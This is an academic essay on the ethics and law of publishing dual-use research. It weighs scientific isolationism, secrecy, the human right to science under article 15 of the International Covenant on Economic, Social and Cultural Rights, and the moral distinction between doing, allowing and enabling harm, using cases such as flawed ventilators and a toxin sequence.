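Whoever decides whether to publish may be a scientist, a journal editor or a government. Besides the possible uses of the knowledge, it may matter whether the knowledge is valuable in itself or whether the decider has promised to publish. Douglas sees two obvious ways to deal with the problem. One is a use assessment, which means working out how people are likely to use the knowledge and deciding partly on that basis. The other is to escape the problem by finding a way to prevent misuse without losing the benefits, as an engineer does when she waits for the pump company to repair every pump before she publishes.

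Many scientists have held that they may decide what to study and publish without morally assessing how others are likely to use it, a view Douglas calls scientific isolationism. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, said that the use and misuse of knowledge were matters for politicians, engineers and technologists.

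Scientific libertarianism is the view that the state and other outsiders should leave scientists free to choose their own aims and methods. People often confuse it with isolationism. Libertarianism could give a government a reason not to censor a paper, but it doesn't help a scientist decide whether to publish when nobody is trying to stop her. If isolationism were true, it would resolve her problem and every other dual-use problem, because scientists could ignore the risks that create them.

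Douglas's case against isolationism starts with a comparison to other trades. Most people think that arms manufacturers should consider how a customer is likely to use their weapons, and that companies selling cleaning chemicals should consider whether a customer is likely to make illegal drugs from them. A manufacturer may object that it does not intend the misuse and is not directly responsible for it. This may weaken its duty to consider likely uses, but few people think it removes the duty. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so Douglas presumes that scientists have the same duty unless someone can show a relevant difference.

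A scientist who publishes a method supplies everyone at once and cannot take it back, whereas a chemical company can stop supplying a customer who turns out to be a criminal. This difference strengthens his case, because it gives the scientist more reason than the company to think about uses beforehand.

Defenders of isolationism might point to another difference, that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Douglas is willing to grant this, but it does not follow that nothing else matters. Isolationists would need to show that the value of knowledge always or almost always outweighs practical harms and benefits. Douglas replies that if it did, governments should arguably spend vastly more on science and fund hospitals, schools and defence only as far as they help science progress. Hardly anyone believes that, and anyone who rejects it accepts that other goods can outweigh knowledge.

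### Uncertainty about uses

A more practical defence is that nobody can predict how others will use scientific knowledge. Scientists often cannot tell what a project will discover, and even when they can, they may not foresee what people will do with it. Polanyi, for example, could not think of a use for relativity.

Douglas thinks isolationists would go too far if they concluded that assessing how a finding might be used is futile. Such predictions can be useful even when they are uncertain. For example, terrorists are more likely to use a finding if there is a clear way to turn it into a weapon and good evidence that they want such a weapon than if neither is true.

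Isolationists could still argue that assessments take more effort than they are worth, because a scientist who investigated the possible uses of every experiment would have little time left for experiments. Douglas suggests that a specialist agency could do most of the work, and that rough rules are often enough, such as assuming that research with obvious applications in war is more likely than other research to have military uses. He also returns to the example of the arms trade. A government deciding whether to let companies sell weapons to rebels in a civil war can't be at all sure what will happen to the weapons, especially in the long run, but nobody would excuse it for not thinking about the question.

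The comparison with the rebels fits some sciences better than others. Weapons have a narrow range of uses, while a theory in basic physics may have uses nobody can imagine. Douglas accepts that uncertainty is probably less of a problem in the applied sciences, and notes that much of the uncertainty about what a project will discover disappears once the discovery exists. Uncertainty is therefore a much better reason for letting scientists follow their curiosity than for publishing a finished method whose main use is obvious.

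### Leaving the assessment to others

Douglas then considers a weaker view, Restricted Isolationism, which exempts individual researchers and research groups but not governments or the scientific community as a whole. One argument for it is that a single scientist can't change anything, because someone else will soon make and publish the same discovery. Douglas doubts this. In January 2012 the leading H5N1 researchers agreed to pause their transmission experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. A year might be long enough to prepare new rules or defences. Even a short delay could grow, since later discoveries depend on earlier ones.

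He adds that scientists may have a reason not to join a group that collectively does wrong, even if their own contribution makes no difference. Many people try to reduce their carbon emissions for the same reason. A deontologist should take this point seriously, because it would hold even if the pause had protected nobody.

Douglas finds the argument from a division of moral labour more promising. A lawyer normally argues for her own client and relies on the court to be fair to the other side. A shopkeeper may cut prices to drive out a competitor and leave the government to regulate the market for the common good. Similarly, scientists might pursue the truth and leave regulators to assess the risks. This would avoid duplicate assessments and leave them to people with expertise in security, who could often assess a whole type of research at once.

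This arrangement makes sense only if the regulators do their part, and in 2014 Douglas thought that they often did not. Ethics committees looked at how researchers treated their human subjects and generally ignored what others might do with the results. Most funders considered the good uses of research but not the bad ones. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a similar gap at journals. When Resnik and his colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers.

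Better regulators would solve that difficulty, but they would not answer another of Douglas's objections. He compares a system in which scientists never think about misuse with one in which they make at least a quick assessment whenever there is a clear and severe danger that regulators have not removed. Such cases are rare, so the assessments add little work, and they might prevent a catastrophe. It is hard to see how a system without them could be more efficient. At best, then, the division of labour excuses scientists from thinking about misuse in most cases. It does not excuse them when such a clear and severe danger exists, which is normally the only time a dual-use problem arises.

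That seems right, and other professions accept similar limits. Therapists normally leave public safety to the police, but the court in the Tarasoff case did not let them do so once they had recognised that a patient was dangerous. The quick assessment need not be final. Evans (2015) notes in *Dual-use decision making* that people tend to give too much weight to goods close to them, such as a scientist's enjoyment of her own research, and too little to harms that strangers may suffer later. A scientist who notices a serious danger would therefore do well to ask someone with less at stake.

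### Secrecy and its abuses

Resnik worries more than Douglas about the people who keep science secret. Companies may stop their researchers from publishing so that they can apply for a patent first or keep a product from competitors, and in both cases the information usually comes out eventually. They may also want to hide bad news. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a doctor in Toronto, was testing a drug for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, when she saw that iron was building up to dangerous levels in many patients' livers. Apotex, the company paying for the study, tried to stop her from telling the hospital's ethics board and threatened to sue her if she told patients or regulators.

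Olivieri's finding revealed an existing hazard, and silence protected only the company, so her freedom to publish and her duty to warn both supported publishing. Resnik proposes that universities refuse any contract that lets a sponsor block publication of campus research. He would not impose the same rule on companies' own laboratories, which depend on trade secrets. Philip Morris could therefore still enforce the contract it used to silence two of its scientists, who had shown in the 1980s that nicotine was highly addictive. Resnik may be right about contract law, but the company still owed its customers a warning.

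Governments can also restrict too much. Resnik explains that under American law, a restriction on speech must not be so vague that people cannot tell whether it applies to them, or so broad that it deters legitimate speech. Lawyers call this deterrence a chilling effect. A virologist who is unsure whether a rule covers her next paper may choose a safer subject, and nobody will know what she would have found. A more precise rule would help, but a precise rule about dangerous methods is hard to write without describing them.

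Journals and professional associations do not face the same legal limits, but Resnik thinks they still have to balance openness against their responsibility to protect people. He asks them to weigh how grave, probable, imminent and preventable the threat is, and how valuable the paper would be to science and society. They may refuse to publish a paper if the threat meets all four tests and the paper has little value. He does not say what to do in the harder case, when a paper is both very dangerous and very valuable. He later defended the decision to publish the H5N1 papers in full as reasonable, according to the Hastings Center's *The Ethics of Knowledge* (2013).

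Someone who believes in almost absolute openness could use these worries to make a better case than isolationism does. She could agree with Douglas that the uses of knowledge matter morally, but argue that a firm rule in favour of publishing accounts for them better than a fresh decision about each paper. Harmful uses are often easier to imagine than good ones, which may depend on people in other fields, so scientists who decide case by case will withhold too much. Outsiders can rarely check those decisions, because they would need to see the withheld findings. Companies and officials will also be tempted to call a finding dangerous when it is only embarrassing.

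*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 US directive allows the government only to leave fundamental research open or to classify it. Journal editors who received alarming virus papers have almost always published them in full.

This is a good argument against giving officials wide powers to censor. It is weaker against a scientist who withholds her own method, because her decision does not forbid anyone else to publish. Scientists are rewarded for publishing, so she usually has something to lose by keeping quiet, and there is less reason to suspect her motives than those of a company with a product to protect. The argument is also stronger against withholding a whole finding than against withholding only the method.

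If the government may classify some research, somebody has to decide what to classify, and they can only do that by considering how others might use it. So even this defender of openness has to accept some assessment of uses. Her real disagreement with Douglas is about how serious and how clear a danger must be before anyone makes an exception.

### The burden of proof

Scientific freedom puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict publication. *Working with Research Integrity* (2018), a set of guidelines, asks research organisations to justify explicitly any need to keep publicly funded research confidential, and suggests that research be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". This is a sensible default because openness usually helps science, and because the people who impose secrecy often benefit from it.

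To meet the burden, someone has to identify the harm and explain how publication would make it more likely. They should also explain why withholding less, or for a shorter time, would not be enough. The engineer can do this for her program, but the pump company could hardly do it for the fact that the flaw exists. A government that wants to stop the engineer from publishing needs a stronger case than she needs to hold back her own work, because it would also override her claim against interference.

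But the burden of proof on critics of publication can be too heavy. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes a default in debates about dangerous biology, in which critics have to substantiate the risks while everyone assumes the benefits. The freedom to publish does not justify that difference. Scientists who defend a dangerous paper by saying it will lead to vaccines should have to explain who will make the vaccines and how they will reach the people who need them. It is also unreasonable to demand proof that somebody will misuse a method, since that proof might not exist until somebody has misused it. Whoever wants to publish a method should have to respond if there is credible evidence that it works, that it could cause grave harm, and that the harm would be much more difficult to cause without it.

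## What does the human right to science require?

International human rights law also puts the burden of proof on those who restrict science, and sets out what they must prove. The rules come from article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), under which everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The article also protects authors' moral and material interests in their scientific work.

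Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, words the right slightly differently. It recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", and commits states to conserving, developing and spreading science and to respecting "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Lawyers call all of this the right to science. Both the engineer who found the flaw in the insulin pump and the patients who wear the pumps have this right.

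### Whom the right binds

The Declaration is not a treaty, so the right's legal force comes mainly from the Covenant, which took effect in 1976 and binds only the states that have joined it. UNHCR's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a list of parties last updated in July 2024, includes China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Israel. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. The United States signed in October 1977 but never ratified. Its government has long been reluctant to recognise economic and social rights, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, therefore has no treaty obligation to carry out article 15. It has ratified a companion treaty, the International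 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression but lets states limit it to protect national security.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of independent experts, monitors the Covenant and explains how it understands each right in general comments. Its *General comment No. 25* (2020) explains article 15. Global Campus of Human Rights' *A Very Short Introduction to General Comment No. 25* calls it "authoritative guidance". General comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but a government that departs from this one should be able to say why.

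Governments have mostly neglected the right. The Committee observed that science is among the subjects governments cover least in their reports to it. The Committee maintains, however, that courts can enforce the right, and at least one has. *The right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications* (Shaheed, 2012), a report by the UN's expert on cultural rights, cites a 2001 judgment of Venezuela's Supreme Court. The court found that the national social security institute had violated the right by failing to supply HIV drugs regularly.

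### Knowledge as a benefit

The Committee thinks governments must do more than make sure that people get the vaccines and machines that science produces. In paragraph 8, it counts scientific knowledge as a benefit in itself, along with material products and science's help in making people critical and responsible citizens. It also thinks that everyone has a right to take part in science. The English text of the Declaration mentions only a right to "share" in scientific advancement, but the French, Spanish and Russian texts refer to participating in it. Withholding a method therefore deprives people of something even if they receive every product based on it.

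In paragraph 13 the Committee says that freedom of research lets scientists set the aims and methods of their research, work with colleagues abroad, question the ethics of a project and withdraw from it. They may also share data and analysis with policymakers and, "wherever possible", with the public. The Committee adds that this freedom is not absolute. It concludes in paragraph 50 that scientists have "in principle" a right to publish their results. This is a right not to be stopped from publishing, so it does not settle whether the engineer ought to publish her program.

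It is not obvious what counts as a result in AI research. *Position* (2025), a paper on the research exemptions in the European Union's AI Act, notes that the main machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models. Uploading a model might therefore be an integral part of the research, but the paper concedes that researchers could do the core work without uploading the model. A right to publish a paper about a model may not include a right to release the model.

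In paragraph 17, the Committee asks states to make information about the risks and benefits of science accessible to everyone without discrimination. In paragraph 53, it describes secrecy as "in principle contrary to the integrity of science". Paragraph 56 sets out the precautionary principle, which calls for action against unacceptable harm even when scientists are not certain that it will occur. Harm is unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. In paragraph 57, the Committee says that in controversial cases the public should learn of the risks so that society can decide whether to accept them.

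These paragraphs support a duty to warn much more clearly than a duty to reveal methods. People deciding whether to allow research on a virus need to know how deadly it might be, how it could escape and whether doctors could treat it, but they do not need instructions for making it. The Committee does not say how much detail the public should have, however, and a government could issue a warning too vague for anyone to tell whether to believe it. Independent experts would then have to see the evidence and report on it.

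### Companies and contracts

The Covenant binds states, so the Committee deals with companies by asking states to regulate them. Under paragraph 43, states should stop private investors from unduly influencing the direction of research or restricting scientists' freedom. In paragraphs 58 to 62, the Committee accepts that private research can help people enjoy the right, but it warns of conflicts of interest, such as when tobacco companies paid for research related to their own business. It also sees problems with intellectual property, because private money may go to profitable research instead of neglected diseases, some rules delay the sharing of information, and patent holders can set prices that poor people cannot pay.

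In paragraph 75 the Committee calls for laws that impose human rights due diligence on companies, especially big technology companies. These companies would have to look for ways their work might violate people's rights and take reasonable steps to prevent this. Under paragraph 84, states should make sure the multinational companies they control do the same abroad.

Under paragraph 50, the part most relevant to dangerous findings, the state should ensure that any contractual restriction on a scientist's right to publish is consistent with the public interest, reasonable and proportionate, and that the scientist gets proper credit. A contract giving the pump company three months to repair a flaw before the engineer publishes would probably meet these conditions, but one that let Apotex silence Nancy Olivieri about the danger to her patients would fail them.

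### An order not to publish

Any restriction that a state places on the right has to comply with article 4 of the Covenant, which the Committee explains in paragraph 21. There are four requirements:

- legality: the law must provide for the restriction;
- general welfare: its only purpose must be to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society";
- compatibility: it must be compatible with the nature of the right, which means leaving the right's minimum core intact;
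- proportionality: if several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts rights least, and the burdens must not outweigh the benefits.

The Committee adds in paragraph 22 that a state has a "strict burden of justification" when it limits the content of research. The state has more latitude to regulate the safety of products or the treatment of research subjects.

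Suppose microbiologists at a public university discover a bacterium whose toxin no existing antitoxin can neutralise. They also work out the genetic sequence a skilled laboratory would need to make the toxin. Their country has ratified the Covenant, and its health minister orders them never to publish the sequence or anything else about the toxin.

The minister needs a legal basis for her order. *Look before you leap* (Donders and Plozza, 2023) explains that UN bodies accept unwritten law as "law", but the law must not be arbitrary, and people must be able to find out what it is and foresee how it will apply. The minister might meet these requirements by relying on a published statute that allows ministers to suspend the publication of methods for mass poisoning, but not by simply telephoning the university's president.

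Preventing a mass poisoning promotes the general welfare, but hiding the bacterium's escape from a government laboratory does not. Citing national security may not be enough to justify the minister's decision. Donders and Plozza report that the drafters deliberately left national security, public order and morals out of article 4 because they did not consider them relevant to economic and social rights. But when states were drafting article 15, some defended the word "indispensable" because it would let them limit research for national security, and Donders and Plozza think that security could be a legitimate aim. If the danger is real, the minister should easily be able to avoid this dispute by explaining whom she is protecting and from what.

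Her order is harder to reconcile with the compatibility requirement. In paragraph 52, the Committee lists states' core obligations, which include removing unjustified limits on access to scientific information and ensuring access to applications of science that are critical to health. Doctors who have never heard of the toxin will not recognise its victims, and nobody outside the university can start work on an antitoxin. A ban on publishing only the sequence would probably leave the core of the right intact.

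The order must also be able to achieve its aim. If a foreign laboratory has already published the sequence, the ban protects hardly anyone and the minister should lift it. If not, she has to consider milder measures. The microbiologists could publish their paper without the sequence, or wait until an antitoxin is ready. They could give the sequence to approved laboratories working on a treatment, and to companies that make DNA to order, which could then refuse suspicious requests. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for sensitive research by AI systems. Trusted institutions would use the systems through a monitored online service, which would verify users' identities, audit their activity and cut off anyone with dangerous intentions.

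A total ban will nearly always be slightly safer than any of these milder measures, so they would almost never qualify if they had to protect people equally well. The Committee asks only that a milder measure be "reasonably capable" of achieving the aim, so the minister may have to accept some extra risk to preserve scientists' freedom. The Committee doesn't say how much, which is a hard question when the harm is mass death.

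An order that met article 4 might cover only the sequence, expire after two years unless an independent panel renewed it, and give approved laboratories access in the meantime. The microbiologists would publish the rest of their paper under their own names, including the symptoms of poisoning. If they thought the order still went too far, they could ask a court to review it, and the minister would have to show her evidence to the judge.

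### A duty to prevent harm

Article 4 allows states to restrict research but does not oblige them to. Donders and Plozza argue that the right to science itself sometimes obliges them to, because people who have a right to the benefits of science also have a right to protection from its harmful effects. A state that knows, or should know, of research that may seriously endanger people should therefore try to prevent the harm, even if that means limiting scientific freedom.

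This is a duty to take reasonable care, so a state does not breach it merely because harm occurs. The state must respond in proportion to how likely, large and irreversible the harm is. Donders and Plozza rule out general control over science and "some form of censorship". Most delegates who drafted the Declaration had similar worries. They rejected a Soviet proposal, supported by Eastern European states and China, to say that science must serve progress, democracy and peace, because they saw it as an excuse for governments to interfere.

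Donders and Plozza also think that the burden of proof is shared. The state has to show that its restrictions are necessary and proportionate, and those who want to use a technology have to show that its possible harms are within acceptable limits. The second requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to sell a new drug, but less so for someone who wants to publish a paper, because few scientists could prove that nobody will misuse their work. The Committee makes a similar distinction in paragraph 57, observing that states apply precaution more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself. But someone who publishes a working program for changing insulin doses comes closer to supplying a product than most authors do.

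The right to life is more familiar and may provide a simpler basis for the duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, starts from this right on the grounds that the other human rights flow from it. Besson (2023) argues in *Anticipation under the human right to science* that a state restricting research to protect life or health is using one right to limit another, whereas duties under the right to science itself mainly protect science as a good in which everyone shares. On her account, the main reason to restrict the toxin's sequence would come from the right to life.

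Besson holds that the right requires states to promote the benefits of science as well as guard against its harms, so a minister who considers only how a finding could be misused neglects part of her duty. Under her account, a state has a duty of precaution when a harm is possible but scientifically uncertain, and a duty of prevention once scientists are certain of it. In either case, the state fails in its duty only if it knew or should have known about the risk and could have acted on it.

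She also thinks that states should not leave these decisions to officials or scientists alone. She cites citizens' juries on genome editing in Britain and Australia, and Swiss referendums on research bans, as examples of public participation. The public can take part even when the methods are secret, because a citizens' jury could decide what kinds of method a government may withhold, and for how long, without seeing the methods themselves.

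Besson criticises the Committee for borrowing a cost-benefit approach from other areas of law. She argues that this approach treats people's rights as quantities to balance and maximise, although human rights are meant to protect individuals against the majority. Deontologists will sympathise, but Besson also says that the balance between the good and bad effects of science is what matters, so she cannot object to all weighing. Her criticism applies better to adding up gains and losses across everybody. Ross weighed duties without treating the sum as decisive, and article 4 works similarly. Even if the minister's total ban did more good than harm, it would be unlawful if it violated the core of the right or if a milder measure would do.

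Besson also objects that the Committee's approach is circular, because it relies on science to judge the dangers of science. Uncertainty about a risk then becomes a reason for more research, which may itself be dangerous. To find out whether a virus could spread between people, for example, scientists may want to make one that does. This is a good reason to let people outside the field help decide whether an experiment should take place, but they will still need scientists to tell them what could go wrong.

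### Research security

Many governments also restrict research to stop foreign rivals from stealing or misusing it, a policy known as research security. In 2016 an American court sentenced Robert Mo, a Chinese national, to three years in prison for conspiring to steal trade secrets from two seed companies. *A Duty to Protect from Science?* argues that research security can be a legitimate way for states to protect their people from the harmful effects of science. Its main example is export controls, which usually make it a crime to share certain military and dual-use technology with foreigners without a licence. These controls limit the right to science but have a clear basis in law.

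The paper expresses less confidence about conditions on funding. Canada withholds research money from organisations that do not comply with its security policy, which can forbid them to work with certain foreign institutions. Such a condition may promote the general welfare, but it does not have the force of law that article 4 requires. The paper also condemns the China Initiative, an American programme that subjected Chinese academics to arbitrary surveillance and malicious prosecutions.

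It goes too far, however, when it argues that states owe the benefits of science only to their own people and may keep knowledge from foreigners for economic advantage. Article 15 gives the right to "everyone". The Covenant expressly allows developing countries to decide how far to guarantee economic rights to non-nationals, which suggests that rich countries do not have that choice. The Committee says in paragraph 82 that states should share scientific information about potential pathogens, since diseases cross borders. A state could probably justify keeping the toxin's sequence from foreign poisoners, but it would be much harder to justify keeping the antitoxin from foreign hospitals to keep its own drug companies ahead.

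### Is there a right to a dangerous capability?

The right to benefit from science may not cover everything that science makes possible, such as the ability to make the toxin. Shaheed counts the methods and tools of science among its benefits, which gives some support to a broader reading, but she also thinks the word "benefits" implies a positive effect on people's well-being and human rights. Donders and Plozza likewise infer from this wording that the drafters did not mean to protect harmful science.

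A lawyer could therefore argue that the right does not cover the toxin's sequence. Or she could argue that the right covers it, because it is scientific knowledge, but that article 4 lets the state withhold it. Under either argument nobody would be entitled to the sequence now, but the two differ as cancelling a duty differs from overriding it. If the right never covered the sequence, the minister would not have to give reasons, set a time limit or let approved laboratories use it. If article 4 merely limits the right, the minister may have to do all three.

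The argument from article 4 is better because governments could easily abuse a rule that excluded harmful science from the right altogether. They would only have to call a finding harmful to avoid justifying their secrecy. The rule would also be hard to apply to dual-use findings, such as a toxin's sequence, which could help a poisoner make the toxin or a chemist design the antitoxin.

UN bodies are only beginning to work out what the right means for AI. In *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, Surasky (2025) complains that the Committee's general comment on the environment, adopted in 2025, leaves AI out completely. Xanthaki, the UN's expert on cultural rights, applied article 15 to AI the same year in *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, but she focused more on creative work than on science.

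The UN human rights office came closer to addressing dangerous capabilities in June 2026. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, its report says that states should check AI systems for human rights risks continuously, from design to deployment, and should refrain from using certain systems or prohibit them if serious risks cannot be effectively reduced. CISAC and other creators' organisations are campaigning at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, against a proposed principle on a "right to use AI". They are concerned about copyright, but the principle would also need to specify whether the right covered only safe services or every capability a developer has.

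People can often benefit from a capability without having it themselves. An AI model that finds flaws in hospital software could help a hospital or a blackmailer. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), a paper on whether human rights give everyone a claim to benefit from advanced AI, lists several ways to share the benefits, including releasing models openly, offering services for free, having governments provide them and coordinating internationally. Of these, only open release would also give the blackmailer the model. The hospital could benefit about as much if someone it trusted ran the model and told it which flaws to repair.

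The right to science therefore entitles people to a fair share of the good a dangerous capability can do, but not normally to the capability itself. A state that arranged such checks only for its richest hospitals would not give people equal access. The other hospitals and their patients would also have a right to know that such models exist and that the hospitals' systems may be at risk.

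## Is publishing a danger worse than staying silent about it?

Publishing a dangerous method may help a killer, while staying silent about a flaw only leaves its victims unprotected. Many deontologists think this difference matters. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm to happen. If a discoverer expects about as many deaths whether she publishes or not, the doctrine therefore seems to favour silence, because by publishing she would help to cause the deaths.

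To compare publishing with staying silent, suppose that two people differ in as little else as possible. Marta and Owen each find a flaw that would let an outsider switch off a hospital ventilator. The flaws are in different makes of ventilator, and neither person had any part in producing the machines.

- Marta publishes the method in full. An extortionist who could never have worked it out for himself reads her paper and attacks a hospital, and two patients die.
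- Owen tells nobody. An extortionist finds the flaw without his help and attacks a hospital, and two patients die.

Both had estimated the chance of such an attack at about one in ten. Neither wanted anyone to get hurt. For the sake of their careers, Marta was in a hurry to publish and Owen did not want to interrupt another project. Either could have prevented the deaths by reporting the flaw to the manufacturer, though Marta would also have had to delay her paper by a month.

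Many people would think equally badly of them. James Rachels used a similar pair of cases in 1975 to argue against the doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

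Warren Quinn replied that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how much blame people deserve when they have no justification. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than a citizen can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Similarly, Marta and Owen may be equally to blame because neither had a good reason, but publishing might still need a better reason than silence does.

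Giving both of them good reasons is therefore more revealing. Suppose each now expects two deaths. Owen stays silent because he needs the time to report another flaw, which would otherwise kill three patients. Nearly everyone would approve. Marta publishes because three patients elsewhere will die unless engineers learn the method and repair their ventilators, and she cannot reach those engineers privately. Some people would approve of Marta for the same reason as Owen, while others would say it is wrong to save three people by giving a killer the means to kill two. But few would let her switch off two ventilators herself to save the three. Publishing seems harder to justify than silence, but easier than killing.

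### Misuse that nobody intends

Marta might say in her defence that she never meant anyone to die. This has some importance under the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even though they may not cause it as a means to the same good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that private persons must never kill intentionally but may defend themselves against an attacker even if they foresee that he will die.

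The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke examines whether the doctrine applies to dual-use research in her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume. In its traditional form, it permits an act with a good and a bad effect under four conditions:

- the act: it must be morally good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- intention: the agent must not intend the bad effect;
- means: the good effect must come directly from the act, not from the bad effect;
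- proportion: the good effect must be desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

Uniacke's example is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. If she swerves, she will avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, but she may kill a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. She is permitted to swerve because hitting him is not part of her plan. If he escaped, she would still have done everything she set out to do. She would not be permitted to swerve towards him to spare a dog, because the good would be too small, or to use an innocent person as a shield to protect the children. She should also sound her horn, because the doctrine requires people to achieve the good without the harm if they can.

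*Double Effect and Dual Use*, an encyclopedia entry, describes double effect and dual use as parallel. Uniacke thinks the resemblance is looser. In one example of double effect, a driver knows that she will very probably hit someone, and she will do so directly. Scientists often cannot tell how likely it is that their findings will be misused, and misuse happens only if somebody else chooses to do wrong.

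Marta meets most of the conditions. Publishing a paper is not wrong in itself, she would have been relieved if nobody had misused it, and her career did not depend on anybody's death. But publishing a month early is not worth a one in ten chance of two deaths, and she could have had nearly all the benefit safely by telling the manufacturer first. Uniacke stresses that the doctrine does not release people from responsibility for harm they foresee. They must take that harm seriously before they act and be able to justify having caused it.

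Hardly any scientist who publishes a dangerous result wants anyone to misuse it, so if good intentions were enough to justify publishing, almost every dangerous paper would be permissible. Williams-Jones (2026) similarly argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that when bioethics focuses on what researchers intended, it overlooks the risks that arise as other people circulate and repurpose their work.

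Intention matters in some disputes over disclosure. Suppose a researcher publishes an attack on ventilators hoping that someone will use it, because she thinks only real deaths will persuade manufacturers to fix the machines. Even if she is right and fewer patients die in the end, she is using the victims as a means, which the doctrine forbids. Another researcher might publish the same attack to frighten the manufacturers into acting. She does not intend any deaths, since her plan works best if nobody carries out the attack, but she still has to show that the benefit is large enough and that she had no safer way to achieve it.

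Owen did not intend any deaths either, so double effect gives no reason to judge Marta more harshly than him. If publishing is harder to justify than silence, it must be because of what she contributed to the attack.

### The extortionist's choice

Marta could also point out that the extortionist killed the patients and was free not to. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, Douglas mentions this as a possible reason to give misuse less weight in deciding whether to publish. The argument is that a scientist whose research is used in an unjust biological attack is at most an accomplice. Douglas does not decide whether it succeeds. He suggests starting from the expected good and bad results of publishing, and giving misuse less weight only if someone can justify doing so.

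Uniacke compares two cases in which someone else does the harm. In one, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless you reveal where a Jewish family is hiding. If you refuse, you foresee the torture but do nothing to make it possible. In the other, you take a job as a bartender, knowing that however careful you are, you will almost certainly one day serve someone who drives drunk and may kill somebody. A scientist who publishes a dangerous method is more like the bartender, because both supply something the wrongdoer uses.

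Uniacke argues that people are answerable for what someone else does if they can reasonably foresee it and give that person the means or the opportunity. This describes Marta but not Owen, who gave the extortionist nothing. Uniacke does not claim that these are the only grounds, so Owen may still have to answer for failing to make an easy rescue. But she thinks that those who supply the means have a stricter duty to prevent the harm than other people do. If Marta learned that somebody was preparing to use her method, she would have to do more to stop him than a bystander who also knew.

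Seumas Miller, another contributor to the volume, bases a principle on this point. He holds that people should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm intentionally if those others would do it given the chance. The principle is not absolute, and it would not stop Marta from giving her method to a manufacturer who only wanted to repair the ventilators.

American law usually holds the criminal alone responsible for a crime that someone else's speech inspired. A speaker may publicly advocate lawbreaking unless the speech is both intended and likely to produce it imminently. Shiffrin (2003), in *Speech, Death, and Double Effect*, defends this rule, arguing that freedom of speech would lose its value if speakers were held responsible for persuading people. But in 1997 an appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for assassins. Shiffrin thinks the best explanation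 is that the publisher had supplied specific information that helped someone carry out a murder, which is different from advocating it. Marta's extortionist likewise needed the method rather than persuasion, so the reason for protecting advocates does little to excuse her.

### Between doing and allowing

Marta contributed to the deaths, but not in the way she would have by switching off the ventilators. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland would call what she did enabling harm, which they distinguish from doing and allowing harm in their book *Responding to Global Poverty*. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains the distinction using their example of a cart that rolls downhill and injures Bill. Sue does harm if she pushes the cart. She allows harm if it is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way. She enables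 harm if she removes a rock that would have stopped it. In that case her action explains the injury, but no complete causal process runs from it to Bill.

Barry and Øverland mostly discuss physical causes, such as the transfer of energy from Sue to the cart. Woollard objects that a bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence. The objection is relevant to publishing, which transfers information rather than energy. But Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, counts selling arms to a regime that terrorises its people as enabling, and considers knowingly giving others the means to do harm a particularly problematic way of contributing to it. Publishing an attack is similar, though Marta, unlike an arms dealer, did not know whom she was supplying.

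To explain why enabling harm is worse than allowing it, Barry asks whether the victims would have been better off if the person had not been there. Marta's victims would have been, but Owen's would have died anyway. Barry and Øverland infer that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. The difference also affects what people owe afterwards. Barry thinks someone who carelessly knocks a person into a pool must sacrifice much more to save them than someone who carelessly fails to warn them. By the same reasoning, Marta would owe the hospital more help with its repairs than Owen.

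Suppose, though, that another researcher was about to publish the same method, so the extortionist would have learned it anyway. Barry discusses a similar case in which ten people, including Susan, separately dump waste in a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream, although the waste from any five would have killed her. He thinks Susan may add her waste if that is the only way to save two other people, but not if Sally would have survived without Susan's waste. Even when her waste makes no difference, Susan has a stronger duty not to dump it than bystanders have to help. Independent rediscovery therefore weakens the objection to publishing, but does not remove it.

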